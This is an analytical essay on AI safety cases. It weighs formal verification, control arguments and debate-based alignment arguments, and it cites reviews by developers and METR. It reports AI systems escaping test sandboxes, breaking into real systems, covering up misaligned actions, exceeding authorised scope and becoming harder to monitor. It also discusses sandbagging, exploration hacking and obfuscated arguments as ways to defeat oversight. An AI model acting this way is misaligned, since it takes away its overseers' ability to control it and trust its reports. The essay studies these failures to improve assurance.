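These results make a direct proof about a frontier model look a long way off, but advocates of formal methods have a way around the problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems in which the AI itself may remain impossible to interpret, as long as somebody can prove that its output is safe. For instance, an AI that manages an electricity grid might submit each plan with a proof that the plan keeps every line within its limits. A simple program would check the proof and reject any plan without a valid one.

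Proving safety properties mathematically requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the AI, or its output, meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

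| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit | Probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
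| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | An automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states (5) | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Ordinary behavioural tests are at levels 1 to 3 of the verifier scale, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. At that level, the tester knows how much of the range of possible situations is still unsearched.

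In their examples, the specification and the world model depend heavily on the task. For an AI that translates programs between languages, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. That can be difficult to write down, but programmers know roughly what it means. For a household robot, the specification includes that no humans are harmed. For an AI that diagnoses disease, the world model includes a model of the human body.

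### Modelling the world and defining harm

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs of this kind will not protect against the most serious AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that certain bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none can prove that its cars won't crash.

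Dickson considers an even harder case from biology, proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years of simulated time. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

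Some of this criticism addresses a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Martinez Suñe objected that their approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. Another reader of Dickson's essay pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested a synthesizer that provably can't make certain named pathogens, which requires comparison with a list but no simulation of human bodies.

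Dalrymple and colleagues had also anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but meeting a strict safety standard would require an extremely accurate model. If an AI agent takes 10,000 steps and its world model errs at most once in a million steps, there could still be about a 1 per cent chance that the model errs at some point and the proof no longer guarantees safety. To reduce that chance to one in ten million, the model would have to err at most once in 100 billion steps. Only evidence about the real world could justify that figure, and such evidence has the limits described earlier for testing.

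Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't seem to follow. Causing harm requires predicting the consequences of one plan well enough for it to work, but a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might submit, including plans designed to exploit the model's errors.

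They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Safety cases share this advantage, but making assumptions explicit doesn't make them more likely to be true.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. If the set is too small, the proof may miss what people actually do. If it includes everything people might do, almost no useful output will meet the specification, because somebody could misuse nearly anything. The result would be sound but too loose to be useful, like interval bounds on a deep network. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit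 it.

#### What counts as harm

Even with a perfect world model, developers would need to specify what to prove, and nobody can yet write "does no serious harm" in a formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it and what they do next. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but to verify this, someone would have to read the chatbot's beliefs from its internals. This is the interpretability problem again, with a stricter standard of evidence.

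Developers often use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as a list of forbidden topics. Even if the stand-in usually tracks harm, it can stop doing so when a capable system searches for outputs that satisfy the rule. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can seriously mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a rule that outputs must be true would let it through.

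Researchers can sometimes define safety for a whole system even when they can't define it for one of its parts. It is hard to state formally what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but much easier to state that the car must not hit anything. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend writing specifications for the complete system where possible. This helps when the harm is a physical event in a limited setting, but much less with a general assistant, which can cause harm in as many ways as its users can.

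These objections differ from the one based on Rice's theorem, which rules out only a method that works for every program. No theorem shows that people can't define serious harm well enough for a proof, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation. But nobody has identified the steps from those definitions to a specification that would cover a frontier model in general use, so this part of the route does not meet the D.C. Circuit's test.

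### How much AI-written proofs would help

Writing formal proofs by hand takes rare skill and a great deal of time. AI systems could change that, because a proof can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, checks every step mechanically and should reject a faulty proof from an untrustworthy AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the checking program can be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

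AI is already reducing the work needed to build verification tools. In two months, a two-person team used Anthropic's programming assistant to build Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 contest. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and does not appear in the organisers' table of incorrect results. Ammann cites another test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Both results suggest that the need for skilled labour will limit formal verification less than it used to, though neither is a proof about a frontier model.

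Making proofs easier to produce does not improve the specification. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but one in a specification of "no serious harm" might not be. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple says that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to exploit than a set of test cases, because the system must prove correctness for all cases. This is true of the proof, but the system could still exploit any gap in the specification.

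Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs. AI could also suggest specifications, criticise them, or find cases where two versions give different results for a person to judge. But a proof checker can't check whether a specification captures what people meant. Ammann says it is an open question how much this work depends on AI systems being aligned and reliable, and whether developers can count on steering frontier models through 2030. If a developer needs a trustworthy AI to write the specification, formal verification can't be what first establishes that the AI is trustworthy.

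AI-written proofs would not remove the looseness either. Gross and colleagues could shorten their proofs only by understanding the network better, and no amount of AI labour would complete an incomplete explanation. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that AI systems might produce better explanations, or replace parts of a network with ordinary programs that are easier to verify. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but thinks building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

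### A change of direction in Britain

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has run the Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check an AI's outputs against a formal specification.

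In November 2025, ARIA abandoned the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team to do the training. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the training into tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs.

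Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, set out the revised plan in May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. His leading candidate for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects other people to produce the most important applications after that.

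ARIA changed course because it was optimistic about AI's ability to write proofs and pessimistic about politics, not because anyone had refuted the original idea. After this change, legislators can expect the programme's early results to mostly concern software and infrastructure. None of its planned demonstrations would show that a frontier model in general use is safe. AISI noted in 2024 that most frontier developers were not using formal-proof approaches and that it was unclear whether these could scale to frontier models.

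### Narrower claims within reach

Formal verification looks much more promising for the software and machines around a model. A developer could try to prove that a sandbox has no connection to the internet, that nobody can log in to a server without the right credentials, or that a monitoring program records every command an AI agent issues. Each claim concerns ordinary software, and engineers can say precisely what it means.

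Attempting such a proof could have exposed the configuration error that let Claude models break into real systems during tests. A verifier that checked the actual configuration against the rule "no route to any outside address" should have failed to find a proof, and engineers could then have stopped the test. A proof about the intended configuration would have missed the error. Attackers can also get around verified software through physical weaknesses in the hardware, so the system description used in a proof has to include whatever an attacker could reach.

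Dickson raises a related problem. Even if a developer publishes a valid proof about a model, someone using an AI system over the internet can't tell whether that model is the one answering. The same doubt applies to any audit or safety case about a named model. Someone might have altered the model after the audit, or a server might be running a different version by mistake.

According to an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights (a model's parameters). While developing it, Anthropic began digitally signing all of its internal token traffic, which has already helped it catch one rare, harmless error. Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because there are several ways to achieve high assurance, some of which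 may not involve a formal proof.

The prototype is a company's check on its own systems. Before a regulator could rely on it, an outsider would have to be able to confirm the result and verify that the weights are the ones the auditors examined. Anthropic would also have to extend it to all the uses that a safety case covers. These look like engineering problems that a deadline could reasonably include. But the check confirms which weights produced an output, so harmful outputs from a model with a hidden harmful aim would still pass it.

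The same is true of a verified sandbox, which restricts what a model can reach but does not change what it would do with access. Most useful models need some access, such as to a company's code or a customer's files, and a proof about the sandbox does not show that the model will use that access safely. The developer would still need a way to catch harmful actions that the sandbox permits.

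## Arguing that a model cannot do serious harm even if misaligned

A developer who restricts what a model can reach, and can catch harmful actions within those limits, may be able to argue that the model's aims don't matter. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument and distinguish it from an inability argument, which relies on no such measures. An inability argument fails for a model that could help build a weapon if nobody were watching, but a control argument could still work if somebody is watching and able to step in.

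In Clymer and colleagues' version, the developer assumes that the model and some of its users will follow their best strategy for causing a catastrophe. Red teamers list the possible strategies, and the developer has to show that none would work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a short template for the resulting argument: the system could cause serious harm but the developer's restrictions prevent it, nobody will modify the system to make it capable of that harm, and nobody will steal its weights.

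The argument has four premises:

1. The developer knows which outcomes would be unacceptable and how the model might bring them about.
2. Somebody has measured the model's ability to do so.
3. The safeguards hold against a model of that ability.
4. The conditions of use stay as they were when the developer assessed them.

All four have to be true, so a reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each, for independent reasons, can be only about 81 per cent sure of the whole argument. To keep the chance of error below 0.1 per cent, she would need to be about 99.975 per cent sure of each.

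### Why the route appeals

A control argument does not require anyone to establish the model's aims. The reviewer in the earlier example could not use tests to lower her estimate of a 1.1 per cent chance that a model misbehaves only when unobserved. With a control argument, she can assume that it does and ask what would happen. The argument is the same whether or not an audit would have missed the hidden aim, and whether the aim came from training or from a dishonest employee.

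Evidence for this argument is also easier to get, because a developer can test the safeguards around the actual model. Auditors of a model's internals have to practise on planted flaws and hope that natural ones are similar. A developer can also repair a weakness in the safeguards without understanding the model better. Much of the remaining work is computer security and monitoring, which companies already know how to do.

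Developers already rely on this reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company depends heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

### Whether the premises hold

#### Known outcomes

A developer can't test safeguards against a strategy that nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. Discovering failures during use is acceptable if the first ones are mild.

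The list also depends on which threats the developer chooses to include. Anthropic's August risk report claims separately that its threat modelling is sufficient, so a reviewer can at least challenge that claim. thezvi does so in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finding it odd that the core threat models leave out cyber risks. A control argument could hold for every threat in such a report without covering a serious cyberattack.

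#### Measured ability

A model's measured ability may understate its real ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research, with access to a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold concerns research ability. The ability to defeat safeguards is probably harder to measure, because a model might have a reason to hide it.

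Anthropic claims only that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also says models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, which would reduce its confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in monitoring.

A developer can allow for this by showing that the safeguards withstand an opponent much stronger than the model appears to be. Human experts can act as that opponent as long as they are better than models at the relevant tasks. Once models overtake them, the developer has to use other models. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to break its containment. If those models are no stronger than the one the developer wants to contain, their failure doesn't show that the safeguards would hold against a stronger model.

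#### Safeguards that hold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a supposedly isolated test environment, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Before this, a reviewer might have accepted that an environment was isolated because it was designed to be. Reviewers should now treat isolation as something that can fail, and ask for evidence of how often it does.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal uses in which a model has tools. The argument therefore depends more on monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model the company released in September, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*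 (2026), the company called the decline serious but said the model still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

OpenAI offers two reassurances. The findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Both are relevant to whether Astra is aligned, but neither helps a control argument much, because that argument assumes an adversarial model and so depends on the adversarial tests. Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 programming tasks. That is probably good news, but if a model is harder to monitor, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that nobody noticed.

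Falling monitorability is a problem for this route because it can weaken the safeguards without anyone changing them. The same monitoring system may catch less misbehavior in a new model than it did in the previous one.

Anthropic's August report says that, with its safeguards, catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment that the company knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, which is the kind a control argument assumes. If "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the safeguards would fail against such a model 40 per cent of the time. Anthropic can still call the overall risk low because it separately argues that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely, which is a claim about the model's aims. Anthropic's own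 wording therefore implies that control alone would not be enough to support its safety case.

#### Unchanged conditions

Anthropic's four break-ins show how the last premise can fail. They happened during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet, so an argument based on isolation would have failed because the tests were not isolated.

Conditions can also change while a model is working. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a static assessment made at the start of its test. A long task can create new risks as it proceeds, and he thinks each change should prompt a reassessment of what the model can do, which tools it can use and whether it should continue. A single assessment before release would not meet this standard for agents that work for days.

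### When the argument expires

Suppose a company's safeguards would hold against four times the ability it has measured, and the relevant ability doubles every six months as it releases new models. The safeguards would then be sufficient for two doublings, or one year. In general, safeguards that hold up to m times the measured ability last for

T = d × log₂ m

where d is the doubling time. If the tests understated the model's ability by half, the true margin is two and the safeguards last six months. If the tests found only a quarter of the real ability, the argument had already expired when the company made it.

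Real abilities are harder to forecast than this because they don't reduce to one number, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. A safety case should therefore include both an expiry date and the events that would end it early. For example, the inability case sketched by Buhl and colleagues also lapses once additional training exceeds a set share of the computation used in pretraining.

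A control argument needs further limits because it also depends on the safeguards. For an invented company that wants its own engineers to use a new model for programming, they might look like this:

| Premise | What the case states | The case lapses early if |
|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes | A list of harmful outcomes, including theft of the model's weights | Anyone finds a serious outcome missing from the list |
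| Measured ability | The model's level on the relevant tests in March | New tests or events in use point to a higher level |
| Safeguards hold | They withstood opponents well above that level | A safeguard fails, or monitorability drops below a stated level |
| Unchanged conditions | The same model, tools and users until 30 September | Anyone retrains the model or gives it wider access |

Somebody has to watch for these events and have the authority to stop the model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs of trouble before the July incident. Reporting delays matter too. Anthropic's August report, as thezvi points out, covered events only up to 15 July. On that schedule, an argument valid for twelve months would have been a month old before outsiders could read it.

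Defenders of the route can accept all of this, because they intend a control argument to cover a limited period while researchers develop better assurance. An argument that holds for only a year is sufficient if a better one is ready by then. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats control as the middle stage between inability and trustworthiness.

I find this reply convincing, but it depends on how developers use the time. They increasingly have models do the research, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. A misaligned model could do the research on its successors' safety slightly badly without taking any single action that a monitor would block. Anthropic's risk report calls this threat diffuse sandbagging, treats it separately from others, and considers it "likely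 to be mitigated" when it comes from known or context-dependent misalignment. If that is wrong, the period of control could end without the better assurance it was supposed to make possible.

The period in which this argument works may also be getting shorter. In 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic still rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low", but higher than for previous models, and thought it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. By November 2026, its rating for Mythos 5.2 was "low". These ratings combine control with other evidence, but they are consistent with abilities growing faster than safeguards.

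### Where it works now, and what remains

Control arguments currently work best for a model that stays on its developer's own computers, does a known kind of work for employees, and has limited outside access. The developer could reasonably argue that such a model will not copy itself to an outside server in the next few months. But isolation has failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so nobody should put the chance of such copying at something like one in ten million.

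The case is harder to make for a publicly released model. OpenAI says that alignment becomes increasingly important as models gain broader access, which effectively concedes that containment then provides less protection. The case is hardest to make for the strongest models. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber ability, and its monitorability has fallen. The argument fails completely for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can run them without the safeguards.

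Several of the remaining steps look achievable within a few years. Developers need to test safeguards against opponents stronger than the model, check continuously that the conditions they assessed still hold, and write lapse conditions that somebody will enforce. Outside reviewers also need much better access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Publishing the details of safeguards could help someone defeat them, so independent checking will depend on reviewers who can see confidential evidence and are free to report their conclusions. METR's later review of the research section shows that a company can grant much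 of that access.

Monitorability is the step whose timing I would be least willing to predict. OpenAI says that preserving it is a core research goal, and that the Astra results reinforce the need to audit alignment without depending on a model's written reasoning. Better monitors may compensate for some of the decline in monitorability, but no one has shown that engineering alone can keep future models as easy to monitor as today's.

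## Arguing that the model itself is aligned

If Anthropic's safeguards would fail 40 per cent of the time against a model with unknown, pervasive misalignment, most of the assurance has to come from showing that such misalignment is very unlikely. If every failure of the safeguards led to a catastrophe, keeping the risk of catastrophe below 0.1 per cent would require the chance of such misalignment to be below one in 400. Keeping the risk below one in ten million would require that chance to be below one in four million.

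Four AISI researchers wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* in 2025 and describe it as the first detailed sketch of an alignment safety case. It concerns a model that is somewhat better than people at AI research and that a company uses internally. The model might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

The company would run two copies of the model. One answers researchers' questions but can't run any code. The other, which the sketch mainly deals with, is an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, get back something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. Each 12-hour run might replace one or two weeks of human labour.

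### How debate training works

If the graders in reinforcement learning can't tell a sound research result from a convincing false one, training may reward an AI system for the false one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having a second, equally capable system point out the flaws.

Suppose the agent claims that a new training method makes models 5 per cent more accurate, and nobody has a week to repeat the experiments. In a debate, one system defends the claim by splitting it into parts: the experiment ran as described, the comparison with the old method was fair, and the gain was not due to chance. Its opponent attacks the weakest part, perhaps by arguing that the old method got less computing time. They keep splitting the disputed part until it is small enough for a judge to settle, such as one line in a log. The judge rules on that line, and the training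 program rewards the winner. If every claim splits into ten parts and the debaters go down five levels, the full argument ends in 100,000 small claims, of which the judge checks only one.

A false claim should have a false part at every level, so a skilled opponent can always lead the judge to a visible error, and lying becomes a losing strategy. Theorists have proved a strong version of this for debaters who have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other. A judge with little time can then get correct answers even to problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check directly. In 2025 it was still unclear whether debate would work for debaters with realistic computing power.

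The safety case needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays the game well is honest, which here means that its answers are nearly always correct.
3. The model stays honest while the company uses it.
4. The company can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

### Playing the game well

The sketch requires both debaters to play well, meaning that neither could gain much reward by changing its overall strategy. Game theorists call this an approximate equilibrium. AISI's researchers would need to prove that debaters of realistic size can reach one, but they did not yet have a complete proof. They would also need evidence that training has stabilized, which is fairly easy to get by watching the rewards level off.

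It is much harder to show that training has reached the right equilibrium. A computer can quickly find the equilibrium of simple games in which one player moves first and every move fits in a table. Debate has far too many possible moves for such a table, and the researchers call the evidence from simple games weak.

They are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Suppose a debater knows a type of counterargument that would win far more often, but uses it only once in a million debates to keep people from learning about it. There is about a 90 per cent chance that it never appears in 100,000 training debates, in which case the rewards level off just as they would if the model had nothing better to try.

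The sketch lists several possible checks. Researchers could freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. But both debaters come from the same model, so the second might be holding back too. Researchers could also sample many answers from a weaker model they trust, and use the best ones to estimate how well the debater should do. AISI's researchers said they did not know how to get a robust guarantee, and strongly expected to need new techniques for examining a model's internals.

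They were still optimistic, and their reason seems sound. Auditors looking for a deceptive model have to decide what deception looks like inside a network. The question in exploration hacking, whether the model is passing up substantial reward, is better defined. The answer is useful only if the reward favours honesty, which is the second claim.

### From good play to honesty

Debate is needed because nobody can check directly that the agent's answers are correct. AISI's researchers therefore compare a debate with an imaginary process that follows every branch of the argument and has a judge assess all 100,000 end points. They need to show that a real debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process is usually right.

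In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem with the first of these steps that experiments with human debaters had exposed. A dishonest debater might support a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step in a reasonable time, and so loses under the older rules, which require a debater to identify a flaw. Researchers call arguments like this obfuscated arguments.

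The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, a newer form of debate in which one side breaks the claim into steps and the other estimates the probability that each step is true. The estimator can then express doubt about the whole argument without locating the flaw. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is 37 per cent. AISI's researchers believed that this form of debate would make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy, but listed this as an open question.

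Small differences in the estimates can also change the conclusion. If the estimator had said 99.99 per cent for each step, the conclusion's probability would have been 90 per cent instead of 37, and no one can estimate probabilities that precisely. The method therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the outcome. The researchers had no evidence that research questions usually have this property. When a question is unstable, prover-estimator debate gives no answer, which is safe but makes a research agent of little use if it happens often.

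Even an exhaustive debate could reach wrong answers. Experienced researchers often know that an idea will fail without being able to give a step-by-step argument, and debate may undervalue this kind of judgment. A debater could also change the meaning of a word between parts of the argument, and a judge who sees only the end points would miss it. Cross-examination can catch this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

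The human judges' random errors should cancel out over many debates, but if the judges share a bias, training will teach the model to exploit it. An AI system that imitates the human judges would do most of the judging, and it might misrepresent them. AISI's researchers expected getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

Experiments offered limited support by the time the sketch appeared. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, often a passage that only the debaters had read. The benefit had not carried over to cases where both had much the same information. This is a serious gap, because a research agent's main advantage over its judges could be skill, which judges can't acquire by reading a quoted passage. Most experiments also used simple debates only a few levels deep.

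### Staying honest in use

A model that was honest in training might behave differently on real work, because the work is unfamiliar or because its honesty was a pretence. The sketch addresses both risks by continuing to train the model while it works. The company holds a debate about every answer and action, and retrains the model at short intervals on the results. Before anyone uses a finished paper, a separately trained checker debates its accuracy several times, and the company rejects the paper if it fails any of these debates.

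The theory behind this gives a limit on the harm. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect reward, the total harm, compared with using an aligned system, would be at most roughly proportional to

ρ k √T

If the agent made 100 times as many decisions, this limit would rise only tenfold, because retraining keeps correcting the model. But if the reward is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the limit becomes

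ρ k √T + ρ ε T

and the second term rises a hundredfold. Retraining can't correct mistakes that the judge doesn't recognise, so they keep accumulating for as long as the company uses the agent.

Continuous retraining also complicates assurance, because the model a reviewer assessed in March is no longer the one in use in April. The reviewer would have to assess the training process instead of a fixed model, and then confirm that the company is following that process. The sketch therefore recommends regular outside verification.

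### How many mistakes the setting tolerates

For the last claim, AISI's researchers assume the worst case, in which a scheming model makes the remaining mistakes on purpose, exactly where the judge can't see them. They argue that the company is still safe if serious sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, an average of 1 per cent of them are bad, and falsifying a paper without the checker noticing would take 30 bad actions. If bad actions occurred at random, only about one run in five million would contain 30 or more. But an average of 1 per cent over 100 runs allows for 1,000 bad actions, and a scheming model could put 30 of them in a single run. To rule this out, the developer would need a limit on bad actions in each run, which is much harder to establish than an average.

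The researchers rely on resetting the data centre to prevent sabotage from building up over several runs. They acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, since they are likely to reason alike. They also note that the number of bad actions needed may fall as retraining improves the agent, and that a paper can mislead without containing a false statement.

A single action might be enough to cause some catastrophes. In such settings the fourth claim is false, and the third fails too because retraining would come too late. The sketch therefore can't support releasing a powerful model to the public. AISI's researchers hoped a company could use an early, honest system for alignment research in a restricted setting. Even there, they did not think anyone could make a strong case with 2025 techniques.

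### What developers argue now

Developers currently argue from observations of their models rather than from a theory of training. Bowman and colleagues published Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 in October 2025. They called it a risk report because they were describing the risk as they saw it and "not currently arguing that we have achieved a specific pre-determined level of risk". In the full text, Anthropic (2025) adds that its staff did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability.

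The argument rests on three claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, even when told to. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Only the last claim is about alignment. The other two support it, because a model with these limitations would probably have revealed any dangerous goals. In one test, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to do a harmless task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When the model reasoned in writing first, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the secret task.

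METR and a separate team at Anthropic reviewed the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low but doubted part of the reasoning. A model might not need written reasoning to recognise a test or conceal a bad aim, because reinforcement learning could make both almost automatic. Anthropic had penalised Opus 4 when it caught the model cheating on tasks, which might have taught the model to cheat more discreetly. METR also gave little weight to the auditors' discovery of the planted aim in Anthropic's model organism. That behaviour was common and easy to trigger, so finding it was little evidence that they would catch something rare.

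The review changed the report. An earlier version of METR's assessment listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This matters because such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. An outside reader of the original draft could not have discovered this. METR's own checking was also limited, because it wanted to interview employees to verify the company's answers but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

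Anthropic warned in the same report that near-future models could subvert many of the assessments it had used. Within months, the supporting claims were weaker. In the update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases covered up what they did. It did not think this implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm.

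#### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", much as it had for Opus 4. METR also reviewed this assessment, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places. When Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, it reported that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties. The company's rating, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

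Three weeks later, the rating was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) dates the change to the risk report of 14 August, and Anthropic kept the new rating for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the system card for those models, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. So the rating changed because Anthropic learned that it understood its models less well than it had thought, not because it had found a dangerous aim.

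The August report also covers an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2, which its staff use heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. This undermines the kind of support that the claims about ability gave in 2025. Anthropic now relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Without such abilities, a severely misaligned model would probably have left signs. Anthropic has seen none, but their absence is much weaker evidence if the claim is false.

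The change of rating is hard to interpret without numbers. "Very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million, and a regulator whose limit was 0.1 per cent couldn't tell whether either rating met it. Still, Anthropic publicly changed its estimate for the worse. thezvi, who was sceptical of these reports at first, came to appreciate how much alarming information the August report contained that Anthropic didn't have to publish.

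### When a model fails its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. So a developer's alignment tests can produce unfavourable results, and the developer will sometimes act on them.

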